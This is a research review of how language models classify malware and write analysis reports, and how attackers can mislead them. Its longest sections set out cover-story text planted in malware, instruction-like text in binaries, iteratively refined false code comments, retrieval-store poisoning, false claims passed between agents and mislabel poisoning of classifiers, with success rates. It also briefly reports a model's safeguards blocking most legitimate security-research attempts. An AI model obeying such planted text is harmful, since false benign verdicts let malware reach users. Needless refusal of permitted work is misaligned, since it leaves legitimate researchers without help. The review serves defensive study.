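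### Project Ire's two sets of results

Microsoft has published error rates for Project Ire, its agent that examines a program function by function. The first test used malicious Windows drivers from a public database of drivers that attackers use to bypass security controls, and clean drivers from Windows Update. Project Ire had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83, and flagged 2% of the clean drivers.

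The second test used nearly 4,000 files that no automated system at Microsoft had been able to classify, all newer than the models' training data. Microsoft reports a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.26 and a false-positive rate of 4% on these files. These figures imply that a little over half of the files were malicious, and that the system caught somewhat under 600 of those and missed around 1,600.

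The precision of 0.89 depends heavily on the share of malicious files in the test. If only 1% of 10,000 files were malicious and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, Project Ire would raise 26 correct alarms and 396 false ones, a precision of about 6%. It would probably do better on ordinary files than on ones chosen for their difficulty, but an operator still cannot assume that nine in ten of its "malicious" verdicts will be right.

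Project Ire's validator draws on statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers. It can catch unsupported claims but is less useful when the evidence is faulty. After the validator flagged the mistaken claim about a defence against debugging, Microsoft fixed the problem by changing the decompiler's rules.

Experts are not a perfect standard either. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that in several cases the Project Ire agent contradicted a human expert and turned out to be right.

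Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, published in June 2026, describes a newer example. The security company Acronis had already analyzed LOTUSLITE, a backdoor, or program that gives an outsider hidden access to a computer. Microsoft gave Project Ire a variant that only one of 72 antivirus engines flagged. In a single run, without outside information, the agent judged it malicious, and its description of the variant's installation, commands and communication format matched Acronis's analysis.

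The same file shows how names can mislead a model. One function's name suggested that it worked with a network driver, but it only set the program to start automatically. Project Ire noted the suspicious name and did not claim that the program intercepted traffic. Microsoft warns that a less careful agent might have made that claim, leading defenders to write detection rules for behaviour that wasn't there. The file also contained the name of a known hacking group in plain text, which could have been a boast or a deliberate plant. Project Ire did not attribute the file to anyone.

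This test covered one file, which Microsoft had found by searching for samples that behaved like the malware in Acronis's report. The agent worked blind, but the people who chose the file had good reason to think it was malicious. The test therefore did not measure false alarms.

The system's status in 2026 is unclear from outside Microsoft. In 2025, Microsoft said that its Defender organisation would use the prototype under the name Binary Analyzer. Microsoft's undated project page, *Project Ire*, still describes this as a future plan. It repeats the driver results but omits the weaker results from the harder test.

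### Uneven answers and missing ones

A single trial run can hide how much a model's answers vary. *Choose your fighter*, a 2026 evaluation by Cisco Talos, covers 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting from Anthropic and OpenAI. The reasoning setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models had to examine about 80,000 log records from a company network and decide whether they were real or computer-generated. This task requires many of the same skills as investigating an incident but involves no malware files.

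All the logs were synthetic, but the models were told that they might be real. Each model examined them in four roles, such as threat hunter or network analyst, and gave a score from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic). Talos averaged the four scores and repeated the exercise five times for each combination of model and setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting did best, with a median of 96.25. The tenth-best combination had a median of 58.25. Because the test included no real logs, a model could have scored 100 by calling everything synthetic, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell real logs from synthetic ones.

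Its results on consistency are more useful here. GPT-5.6 Sol at the "high" setting had a median of 87.25, but its five results on identical data ranged from 70.25 to 89.50. More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 gained eight points between the medium and high settings and lost 9.5 at the next one, while GPT-5.6 Luna got worse with every increase. Models prompted to act as threat hunters also typically scored the logs five points higher than those prompted to act as detection engineers.

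Some runs produced no usable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the required output format in 10 of 27 attempts at the high setting and 15 of 29 at the maximum setting, but in none at the two lower settings. Cisco Talos left out Anthropic's Fable model because safeguards blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, even though the account belonged to a programme that relaxes them for recognised security professionals. No attacker had tried to cause these failures, but a gate that fails open would release a file after each one.

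### A clean file with an alarming report

G DATA's *LLMs in Security Research* (2026) describes a case in which someone sent the company a sample that its products had not detected, with a link to an online article that supposedly analysed it as malware. G DATA's analysts examined the file and found it clean, so the article was either wrong or about a different file.

G DATA's analysts could not tell whether the article was wrong, because it did not include the hash of the file it described and might have been about a different file. It listed the identifiers of some browser extensions, but the article was already several months old, and those identifiers now led to different files. The analysts thought the wording sounded machine-written, but G DATA did not treat that as proof and considered authorship secondary.

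A hash in the report would have let the analysts check within seconds whether they had the right file. If they did, they would have known that the report was wrong. Without the hash, they spent time on the case and could not correct the article, which other readers might still find and cite. Most downstream consumers would not have examined the file.

### Why the trials disagree

The most obvious difference between the tests is the files they used. Microsoft's harder test used only files that other systems could not classify, whereas VirusTotal used every file of one type that arrived in a day. Program size also matters. In Sava and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified 78% of the smallest malicious programs, but only 33% of the largest.

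Reliability varies just as much by task. Quesma's *Introducing BinaryAudit* asked agents to find backdoors hidden in compiled programs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time, and most models often flagged clean programs. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) describes a harder task than giving one verdict on one file. Models had to complete an eight-stage investigation of fast16, a sabotage program from 2005, in which new evidence repeatedly overturned earlier conclusions. Only two of six model families finished, and both made real errors.

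Models can also reach very different results from the same evidence. Choi gave six of them identical bundles for 1,195 programs. Overall accuracy ranged only from 86% to 96%, but the share of clean Windows programs they flagged ranged from 0.3% to 18.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the most false alarms but also missed the least Windows malware, under 1%.

A model may score well on such a test without understanding the code. Choi trained a simple classifier on five surface features: processor architecture, file size, byte randomness, whether the file was packed and whether it had a signature. On Windows programs, its accuracy averaged 93.6% across the clean and malicious groups, compared with 92.4% for the average language model. The classifier could do this because 88% of the collection's 32-bit Windows programs were malicious, compared with only 14% of its 64-bit ones. It had the advantage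 of being trained on the same collection, but the language models may have relied on similar clues.

Sava and colleagues labelled a file benign if no engine on VirusTotal detected it and malicious if at least ten did, and left out files with one to nine detections. By that rule, the Mac program that Code Insight caught would have counted as benign on the day it arrived, and Code Insight's correct verdict as a false alarm. The rule would have excluded the LOTUSLITE variant, which had one detection at first and seven a week later. Such labels are practical for hundreds of files, but they measure agreement with the antivirus engines.

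G DATA applied a stricter standard to far fewer files, checking the report's individual statements against the analyst's own work. A report that correctly called a file malicious but named the wrong server would pass Choi's test and fail G DATA's. Such an error could harm the server's owner if a blocklist picked it up.

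## Controlled attacks on the model that writes the report

Researchers separate an attack's effect from a model's ordinary mistakes by running the same malicious file through the model twice, once unmodified and once with misleading text inside it. The most direct experiment of this kind on malware reports is *ALIBI*, published in September 2026. Choi and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 Pro to call 30 of 35 malicious Windows programs benign, using misleading text that contained no instructions to the model. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of them benign, though both often gave a weaker verdict than "malicious".

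### The cover-story experiment

The experiment assumes an attacker who already has working malware and wants it to pass an initial static check. The attacker can submit a modified file and read the resulting report, but can't see the operator's instructions, the model's internals or anything the pipeline does with the report. Each file gets one query, and the attacker doesn't adjust the text in response to the result.

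The modifications don't change the program's code or imports, so every suspicious feature stays visible to the model. They add material that never runs and change some of the file's descriptive data. The added text presents the malware as part of a legitimate security product.

Choi and colleagues took 50 malicious Windows programs and 40 malicious Linux programs from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, and fixed both sets before the attack. The same evidence builder processed the original and modified files. It supplied the models with metadata, imports and readable strings, but no decompiled code or sandbox record. All three models ran with reasoning modes on.

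The study orders the four verdicts by the response they trigger and numbers them: benign (0), unknown (1), suspicious (2) and malicious (3). Unknown ranks below suspicious because it prompts no immediate action from an analyst. Three measures follow, all calculated over files that the model called malicious before the attack:

- strict rate = files that moved to benign ÷ files that started as malicious
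- soft rate = files that moved to any lower verdict ÷ files that started as malicious
- mean downgrade = the average of 3 − *t*, where *t* is the number of the verdict under attack

Gemini called 35 of the 50 unmodified Windows programs malicious, and the study used only those 35 for its main results. This keeps Gemini's existing mistakes from being counted as successes for the attack. Choi and colleagues used the same 35 files for the other two models.

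| Files | Model | Benign under attack | Any verdict below malicious | Mean downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Windows | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 (85.7%) | 31 (88.6%) | 2.60 |
| 35 Windows | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 (71.4%) | 0.80 |
| 35 Windows | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 (42.9%) | 0.43 |
| 40 Linux | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 (40.0%) | 18 (45.0%) | 1.25 |
| 40 Linux | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 1 (2.5%) | 0.05 |
| 40 Linux | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 (7.5%) | 0.10 |

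Gemini's mean downgrade on the 35 Windows files was 2.60 steps, with 30 files falling three steps to benign and one falling a single step. GPT's mean of 0.80 means that 22 files ended as suspicious and three as unknown. All 15 of Claude's ended as suspicious. An approval gate that released only benign files would have let through 30 of these programs with Gemini and none with the other two models.

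The attack also lowered confidence on some files whose verdict didn't change. GPT's confidence fell by 0.074 on ten files that stayed malicious and by 0.068 on nine that stayed suspicious. Claude's fell by 0.019 on 20 files that stayed malicious. Gemini's didn't change on the four files it still called malicious. If a rule blocks only files above a fixed score, a drop of 0.07 could let a file through, but a drop of 0.02 rarely would.

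### Checking the downgrades

GPT's 25 downgrades are probably an overcount. The paper's table of unchanged verdicts lists nine files that GPT called suspicious both before and after the attack, so the cover story cannot have caused those verdicts. The soft rate counts them anyway because it uses Gemini's first verdict as the starting point for all three models. The nine files are probably all among the 35 Windows files, but this isn't certain, because the table also lists one such file for Gemini, which had called all 35 malicious. If all nine are among the 35, the attack lowered GPT's verdict on at most 16 files, out of at most 26 that GPT had originally called malicious. Claude also has one such file, which would reduce its count from 15 to 14 if the file is among the 35.

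Using Gemini's baseline may also miss some successful attacks, because it leaves out any file that GPT or Claude first called malicious but Gemini did not.

Choi and colleagues did not filter the Linux files, so the rates cover all 40. The paper gives no verdicts for the unmodified versions, so some of Gemini's 16 benign verdicts may be mistakes it would have made without an attack. On Windows, Gemini failed to call 15 of the 50 unmodified programs malicious. The missing baseline matters little for GPT and Claude, which still called 39 and 37 of the 40 attacked files malicious.

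Each verdict comes from a single run, and a model's verdict can change between runs. Choi's *MARS* used the same four verdicts and ran three other models ten times on identical evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict every time for 13 of 15 malicious Windows programs, but GLM-5.2 did so for only six and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for only five. If GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 vary as much as those two, some of their moves from malicious to suspicious would have happened without the cover story. Chance probably doesn't explain 30 moves from malicious to benign, though. When Choi and colleagues repeated the attack on Gemini as the baseline for a test of defences, the verdict changed to benign for 29 of the 35 files.

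The rates are also imprecise because they come from only 35 files. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 94% for Gemini's strict rate. The result for GPT and Claude, zero out of 35, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so an operator who relied on either model never to clear such a file could still be releasing up to one in ten.

The models differ in age as well as maker. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and was no longer Google's newest model when the study appeared, and GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are both newer. Newer models may resist cover stories better, and the study can't separate the effect of age from differences between the companies' models.

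Choi and colleagues did not run the modified malware either. They argue that it must still work because they left its code, imports and entry point unchanged. That is reasonable, but some programs check their own files for changes and might not run once modified.

Choi and colleagues tested only the report, not an alert queue, an approval gate or any other system that might use it. For calculating escapes, their result helps to estimate *p*, the chance that an attacked malicious file gets a benign report. The paper doesn't give Gemini's verdicts under attack for the 15 Windows files outside the main set, so *p* over all 50 files could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

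### Explanations and orders

Choi and colleagues also tried text that directly ordered Gemini to change its verdict. None of the 35 files became benign. The paper mentions this result only briefly, without a table. It does not report how many files were downgraded to suspicious or unknown, or whether the same text worked on GPT or Claude. Still, the difference between 0 and 30 on the same model and files is large, and it is a useful control because it shows that adding text to these files does not by itself make Gemini clear them.

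An order is easy to recognise as out of place, since an ordinary program has no reason to tell an analyser what to conclude. If the model ignores it, the suspicious evidence is as strong as before. A cover story changes what the evidence appears to mean. Both spyware and security products may capture the screen and monitor other programs, so the model has to judge which explanation fits better, and the attacker has supplied the harmless one. The model can therefore reach the wrong verdict even when it follows its operator's instructions.

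This does more damage if models check reassuring claims less carefully than alarming ones. Liu and Gao (2026) found this pattern in *Trusting the Tool*, at least when models audited source code for security flaws. They gave models flawed and fixed versions of C and C++ functions, along with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes contained false claims that a missing safety check was present, and others contained false claims that an existing check was missing.

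The false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a repeat with seven more models, false assurances again changed verdicts more than false alarms did.

Liu and Gao presented the notes as the output of a tool, which is more trustworthy than text inside suspected malware. Their result may therefore overstate how readily a model accepts a cover story. The result also suggests that an attacker using this method would find it harder to get a harmless file labelled malicious than to get a malicious file labelled harmless, but none of these experiments tested that on malware.

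When Claude kept its verdict that a file was malicious in the *ALIBI* experiment, it often reasoned that the cover story was itself suspicious, since legitimate products rarely contain text defending their behaviour to people who reverse-engineer them.

Planted orders can still work. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) compiled 20 harmless Linux programs in matched versions, with and without planted text that imitated guidance for the analysis. When asked what to do next, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases with the text and in none of 40 without it. The models were choosing an action rather than a verdict, and planted guidance may have the most influence on that kind of choice.

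The effect did not appear in every set-up. In a later test with 16 other programs and real analysis tools, Santos-Grueiro confirmed that the planted text reached the same two models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. A broader study of 30 programs and four models, which tested false claims as well as orders, found a shift of about four percentage points towards the attacker's target, but the uncertainty range included zero.

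The format of the report can matter as much as the model. In Choi's *MARS* experiments, models either gave a verdict directly or listed claims about the file, which ordinary software then scored. Choi inserted instruction-like text into the evidence for malicious files and found no clear overall effect on either method. However, when Gemini 2.5 Flash listed claims, the inserted text removed the alert from 28 of the 44 malicious files that had previously raised one. Gemma4-31B lost 5 of 75 alerts under the same conditions, and GLM-5.2 lost none of 64. A null result for one model and format is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

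### How well the story fits the file

Before the main test, Choi and colleagues compared three kinds of cover story on Gemini, using the same 35 Windows files. A general claim that the file was for academic research changed Gemini's verdict to benign for 14 files. A claim that the file belonged to an authorised security test did so for 18, and the security-product story did so for 29.

The difference probably comes from how much each story explains. The research claim does not explain why the program would capture the screen, and the testing claim justifies intrusive behaviour only in general terms. But a security product would be expected to have many of the features that made these files look malicious.

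The research claim produced fewer benign verdicts than the testing claim but more downgrades overall (24 against 21). When the excuse was weak, Gemini often lowered its verdict only to suspicious. The testing claim would therefore be more dangerous for an approval gate that stops suspicious files, while the research claim might do more harm in an overloaded alert queue.

For the main test, Choi and colleagues added further details that agreed with the security-product story. Benign verdicts rose only from 29 to 30, so the story itself appears to account for nearly all of the effect. The team had also picked this story as the best of three using the same files as the main test, so 85.7% may be somewhat optimistic for unseen files. The gap between 29 and 18 is too large for that choice to explain much of it.

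Choi and colleagues give the same reason for the weaker Linux results. Many of the Linux samples resembled malware that recruits routers and other connected devices into botnets, and there is little reason for a security product to behave like that. This explanation is plausible, but the Linux test also used different files, an adapted story and no baseline filter. A cleaner test would pair the same files with one story that fits them and one that doesn't.

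Added text can backfire. In small pilot tests, the model described the program as masquerading as something else when the text contradicted the file's other features. Large amounts of harmless filler also attracted suspicion.

Choi's *MARS* tested generic reassurance without a tailored explanation. Adding benign-looking material to the evidence reduced the share of malware that raised an alert by 4.4 percentage points, averaged over three models giving direct verdicts. This figure isn't directly comparable with Gemini's 85.7%, because the studies differ in more than the text. Choi changed the stored evidence rather than the files, and the prompts told the models to distrust text from the file. *MARS* also counts a suspicious verdict as a detection, whereas the soft rate counts it as a success for the attacker. By the *MARS* measure, GPT's 22 suspicious verdicts under the cover-story attack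 would all have been detections.

### Attackers who can try again

A real attacker can try more than once. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in a separate paper also titled *ALIBI*, measured how much repeated attempts help against four systems that use language models to find security flaws in source code. These systems do not detect malware.

An attacking model wrote new code with a real flaw, then added false comments claiming that something outside the visible code made the flaw harmless. It read each detector's explanation of why the code was unsafe and wrote comments to answer it. It could choose from ten styles of comment and revise each one up to five times. The attack succeeded if any version changed the verdict to safe.

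Wu and Nita-Rotaru started with 125 programs and scored each detector only on those whose flaws it had found in the uncommented code, which left between 105 and 115 programs per detector. This avoids using one model's baseline for the rest. The attack succeeded on 91% to 100% of these programs, depending on the detector. A single fixed comment, which said the relevant variable was safe but gave no reason, succeeded on only 3% to 17%.

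Most of the gain required few revisions. The first ten tailored comments, before any rewriting, changed the verdict on 43% to 100% of the programs. With the five strongest styles, about 30 queries were enough to reach roughly 90% on every detector. A service that shows its full report to anyone who submits a file gives attackers the feedback this method needs.

The most effective style was a false step-by-step analysis of the code, which succeeded 81% of the time. Comments that attributed the claim to a named analysis tool succeeded 70% to 74% of the time, a plain note 69%, and invented test results only 46%, partly because passing tests would not rule out the flaw. In these runs, the attacking model could borrow successful arguments from other styles, so the rates compare presentation more than content. They support the view that an apparent reason persuades better than a bare assertion,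 though the plain note's 69% shows that a good argument can often succeed when stated plainly.

One of the four detectors had several copies of a model debate each possible flaw before a final panel decided. It failed on all 105 programs. In most cases, the false comment misled the first agent, which was assigned to find the flaw. In the others, an agent assigned to defend the code repeated the comment's argument to the panel, which accepted it. The extra agents did not provide an independent check, because they all read the same false comment.

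These detectors used small or older models, including GPT-4o and a specialised version of a seven-billion-parameter model, so the rates probably don't apply to the newest systems. Liu and Gao cite a study by Thornton that tested 100 samples and found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. That fits with the malware experiment, in which GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never gave a benign verdict. But we can't tell from either result how those models would do against an attacker who reads their answers and tries again, and nobody has yet published that test for malware reports.

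The attacker can also test an attack in private. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) studied automated review of proposed changes to software projects and found that carefully worded descriptions of a change could get known vulnerabilities past the reviewer. Many projects publish their review settings, so an attacker can refine the description against a copy of the reviewer and submit only a version that has already got past the copy.

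### False details with several apparent sources

Most of these attacks target the verdict. Santos-Grueiro also tested whether planted text could get a false detail into the report by appearing to come from more than one source. Three analysis tools examined 16 harmless programs, and each extracted material suggesting a capability the program didn't have. All three findings traced back to the same planted content, either to one location in the file or to a common origin.

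The models then drafted reports from the combined output. A simple rule accepted a claim if the draft cited enough suitable records, and it accepted the false capability in all 32 drafts. In a test on eight of the programs, the models saw only one tool's output at a time, and none of the 48 drafts cited enough records for the rule to accept the false capability.

The combined drafts differed from the single-tool ones in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show exactly why the models cited more evidence. But the tools all worked correctly, and the false claim passed because the rule counted one piece of planted content as several findings. A reader who saw three well-known tools cited for the same capability would have little reason to doubt the claim.

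## Experiments on what uses the report next: other models, case stores and trained classifiers

Santos-Grueiro's rule accepted a false capability in 32 draft reports, but the experiment ended before any alert queue, case store or second model used the drafts. There is much less evidence about this next step than about the report itself, and most of it comes from other fields, such as network monitoring, financial reporting and political judgment. Malware researchers have measured how wrong labels affect a classifier, but they chose those labels themselves instead of taking them from a misled language model.

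### False text in a reference store

Many systems search a store of texts and add the most relevant ones to a language model's prompt before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then picks the closest matches. If a security team stored its old analysis reports this way, the system could add a false report to the prompt whenever a similar file arrived.

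In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write fake threat intelligence reports, which describe attackers and their methods. Professional threat hunters often mistook the fakes for genuine reports. When the team added fake reports to a database of linked security facts, the database returned wrong answers.

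*RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) describes an attack on a more recent system, which protects networks of internet-connected devices. A conventional classifier first identifies the type of attack from network traffic. Retrieval software then looks up a short description of that attack type and the specifications of the device that needs protection. ChatGPT-5 Thinking reads all of this, explains the attack and recommends countermeasures.

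The researchers altered the stored descriptions of 18 attack types, including traffic floods, port scans and password guessing. They could not see inside ChatGPT-5 Thinking, so they trained a small text classifier as a surrogate. It learned to name the attack type from paraphrased descriptions and was right 97% of the time. The researchers then replaced individual words in the original descriptions with near-synonyms until the surrogate named the wrong type.

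ChatGPT-5 Thinking answered from the original and the altered descriptions of 28 attack classes in two public datasets, Edge-IIoTset and CICIoT2023. Eight language models and the researchers scored the answers out of ten for analysis, countermeasures, technical depth and clarity.

| Dataset | Scored by | Original descriptions | Altered descriptions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Language models | 9.85 | 9.23 | 0.62 |
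| Edge-IIoTset | Researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 | 1.04 |
| CICIoT2023 | Language models | 9.69 | 8.62 | 1.07 |
| CICIoT2023 | Researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 | 1.24 |

In one example, changing five words lowered the researchers' score for a port-scan answer from 10 to 8. The new answer cited the same suspicious traffic but referred to "exposed interfaces" without clearly connecting the traffic to a port scan. It also left out a tool made specifically to detect port scans.

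These drops are small, and scores from language models are weaker evidence than missed attacks. An answer that scores 8.5 might protect the network just as well as one that scores 10. The altered text also could not have hidden an attack, because the conventional classifier had already detected it and put its correct name in the prompt. The template for the judging prompt lists the answer from the original description first, so any preference for the first answer would have inflated the drop. The human scorers had also designed the attack. The experiment did not include a comparison with random word changes, so clumsy wording may account for some of the effect.

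Ikbarieh and colleagues had to assume that an attacker could edit the reference store. Someone attacking a malware pipeline may not need that access, because the pipeline itself saves the model's report. The attacker only has to submit a file that leads the model to write a false report.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured harm more directly. In a simulated company network, a language model read security alerts, each with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close any alert it classified as benign. Closing an alert does no harm if another alert about the same attack remains open, so Canale counted the attacks left with no open alert. The model closed 90% of the false alarms it read, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks.

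These losses increased when fields that an attacker could write to contained cover stories, even though the prompt told the model to treat every field as untrusted. The alerts came from log events, not malware reports, but the experiment still shows how much a model that acts on earlier results can lose. The same count would work for a model that reads malware reports.

### Reports inside another agent's prompt

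Some software already passes malware reports to other models. In April 2026, VirusTotal presented two experimental plugins for AI agents that do this, as community projects rather than official products. One of them, hermes-virustotal, adds verdicts and Code Insight excerpts to the prompt, so an agent receives another model's text about a file without requesting it.

The plugin limits this added text to the current session and removes old entries, so a false excerpt should not stay in the prompt indefinitely. Users can turn on automatic blocking, but it applies only to exact hashes that VirusTotal has already flagged. It would miss malware with a false benign verdict and slightly changed copies of known malicious files.

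The other plugin, VT-sentinel, watches the folders that an agent uses and scans new files. By default, it looks up instruction files by their hashes instead of uploading them. This protects private prompts, but an instruction file that nobody has submitted before gets no report.

VirusTotal's announcement describes how the plugins work but includes no test of how an agent reacts to a false excerpt. An agent that has the file could check the excerpt against it, but the plugins are partly meant to make that work unnecessary.

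### What survives from one model to the next

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) measured how much of one model's bias reaches the models after it. The experiment used 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials. In each case, three models in turn judged whether the official should lose office, on a scale from −1 to +1. All three received the same official background material, but only the first saw ten social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. Each model passed its position, confidence and reason to the next.

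The comments shifted the first model's position by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. The effect shrank by 54% over two handoffs, apparently because each model compared the inherited position with its own reading of the background material. Models repeated the inherited position 76% of the time when it came from the same model, compared with 53% when it came from a different one.

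Most of the surviving influence came from the written reason. When models passed on everything, the later two models drifted from their usual positions by an average of 0.097. Removing the reason cut the drift to 0.021, while removing the position and confidence score cut it only to 0.067. Only 4.9% of the first model's reasons repeated a claim from the comments, so a search for copied claims would have missed almost all of the influence.

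The result from Hsu and colleagues applies to models that form their own view, and they gave every model enough material to do so. A language model can give little weight to an unexplained verdict, but an approval gate follows it, so the result doesn't show that a malware pipeline would be safer if it passed on only verdicts.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied a chain of four models in which the later ones lacked the source documents. The first model extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative and the fourth reviewed it for consistency. The researchers planted 346 false figures after the first step, then checked how many GPT-4o could find in each model's output. It found 72.0% in the first output and 50.9% in the last.

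A software check against reference figures found more, and the two methods together found 97.7% of the errors at the start and 76.3% at the end, leaving 82 that neither found. Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to errors changing form. A false cost figure becomes a false growth rate, and then part of a confident explanation of the company's difficulties, by which point the original number may no longer be there to check.

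Some of the 82 errors may have disappeared instead of becoming harder to find. In a related test with a different model, about 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final report even without any checks. The decline in detection may therefore overstate how well the errors were hidden.

The two experiments suggest that later models correct more errors when they have the original evidence, but the experiments differ too much in task and measurement to prove it. Like Singh and Pawar's reviewer, most downstream consumers in a malware pipeline can detect that a report contradicts itself but not that it misdescribes the program.

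Agents don't always use the evidence they have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed agent runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error that no agent had used. The sample included only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents catch such errors in time.

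Hostile instructions can also pass between agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, and 31.2% of attempts succeeded before the researchers added their defences. In one scenario, which closely resembles a poisoned approval, a tool's output corrupts the decision of a compliance-checking agent, and the coordinating agent passes on the approval without rechecking it.

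### How a report becomes a label or an input

A false report can affect a trained classifier in two ways. The simpler way is through the report's verdict, which is used as a training label. Software stores the file's numerical features with a 1 for malicious or a 0 for benign. If a cover story has produced a false benign verdict, the malware's features enter the training set with a 0.

At the next retraining, the classifier adjusts its scores to fit the incorrect label of 0 (benign). It may then give lower scores to similar malware that contains no misleading text, so an attack on one report could also help malware makers who never tried to influence a language model.

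Intermediate verdicts cause a different problem. In the cover-story experiment by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Pro rated most of the malicious Windows files as suspicious. A pipeline that trained only on clear verdicts would leave those files out, so the classifier would learn nothing false from them but would have fewer examples of this malware to learn from.

The other way uses the model's prose as input. Zhao, Wu and Meng (2024), in *AppPoet*, built a detector for Android malware that works as follows:

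1. Software extracts an app's permissions, calls to sensitive functions, web addresses and hardware requirements.
2. GPT-4 writes a short description of each item and then summarises the app's likely behaviour from three angles.
3. An embedding model turns the descriptions and summaries into numbers.
4. A neural network learns from these numbers which apps are malicious, using labels based on VirusTotal results.
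5. For a new app, the system repeats the first three steps, and the network gives a verdict. GPT-4 then writes a report for human readers.

The system correctly classified 97.15% of the test apps. Accuracy fell to 95.11% without the descriptions and to 96.51% without the summaries. An older method that used the same kinds of features and a similar neural network, but no model-written text, reached 96.06%. The text therefore improved accuracy by about one percentage point, but it also made the classifier depend on what GPT-4 wrote.

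False text could mislead this detector both in training and when it judges a new app. The system also stores each description and reuses it whenever the same item appears, which saves money and keeps the wording consistent, but a false description would recur in other apps too. An attacker has little influence over the descriptions of standard Android permissions, because GPT-4 works from their names. But developers choose the names of custom permissions and many web addresses, and GPT-4 describes those too.

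A mistake by the classifier can also affect the final report, because the prompt GPT-4 receives includes the network's verdict on whether the app is malicious or benign. If the verdict were wrong, GPT-4 would probably write a report that justifies it, and a reader might mistake that report for independent support. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the system's accuracy, prompts and reports, but did not test it against apps designed to mislead GPT-4.

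Other detectors use text in similar ways. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) describes a system by Yan and colleagues that generates descriptions of a program's requests to the operating system and turns them into embeddings. *BEACON* (2025) embeds the sandbox's behaviour report directly, which removes one place where a model could introduce a false claim. Malware can still influence the report through the files it creates and the commands it runs.

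*Trident* turns a model's analysis into permanent detection rules. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules from the sandbox records of 4,307 known malware samples. The researchers kept the 8,648 that ran properly, matched the sample they came from and flagged none of 7,006 benign files. These checks limit false alarms, but a rule about an incidental detail that no other malware shares would pass them all and catch nothing new. Experts had already labelled the training samples, however, so Gemini only had to explain why a file was malicious, not decide whether it was.

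### What a few wrong labels can do

Košťál and Jureček (*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, 2026) tested how a malware classifier changes when its training set includes mislabelled malware. They used automated tools to modify Windows malware to evade a widely used classifier. They then added some of the modified files to the training data for new classifiers, varying both the number of files and the share labelled benign. They set aside other modified files for testing.

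In a collection organised by malware family, a classifier trained without the added mislabelled files missed 26.1% of the modified malware. When those files made up 0.5% of the training data, the classifier missed 92.8%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.996 because the researchers calculated it on ordinary test files, so an operator who monitored only that score would have seen no sign of the damage.

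In the same collection, adding modified malware generally made the classifier better at detecting such files if no more than 10% of the additions had wrong labels, and worse if 20% or more did. In the cover-story experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave benign verdicts 86% of the time, well above 20%. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 gave none. If a pipeline used either of those two models and counted all their other verdicts as malicious, the attack might even improve its classifier by supplying correctly labelled examples.

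This comparison is only a rough guide, because the two experiments modified different files in different ways. The 92.8% result comes from an unusually narrow collection, with 17 malware families and many similar samples. Košťál and Jureček tested the classifier trained on this collection without poisoned data on their other, more varied collection, and it found only 27.5% of the malware. The classifier trained on the more varied collection already missed 72.9% of modified files before any poisoning, so it had less room to get worse.

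An attacker would also need many false reports. Poisoning 0.5% of a training set of a million files would take 5,000. To produce that many, they would have to get about 5,800 modified files into the training set at Gemini's 86% success rate, or 100,000 at a 5% rate. At VirusTotal's daily volume, even 100,000 is not impossible. But it would be much harder to get files into the training set of a company that uses a small, selected sample, and a company that checks for near-duplicates might discard most of them.

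*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi et al., 2021) showed that an attacker can damage a classifier without any wrong labels. The attacker gives harmless files an unusual combination of features and lets security companies collect them. The classifier learns to associate that combination with harmless software and later clears malware that has it. Cover stories might create a similar backdoor by accident. The modified files share added material, which also changes their numerical features, so a classifier trained on enough false benign verdicts might treat the material as a sign of safety.

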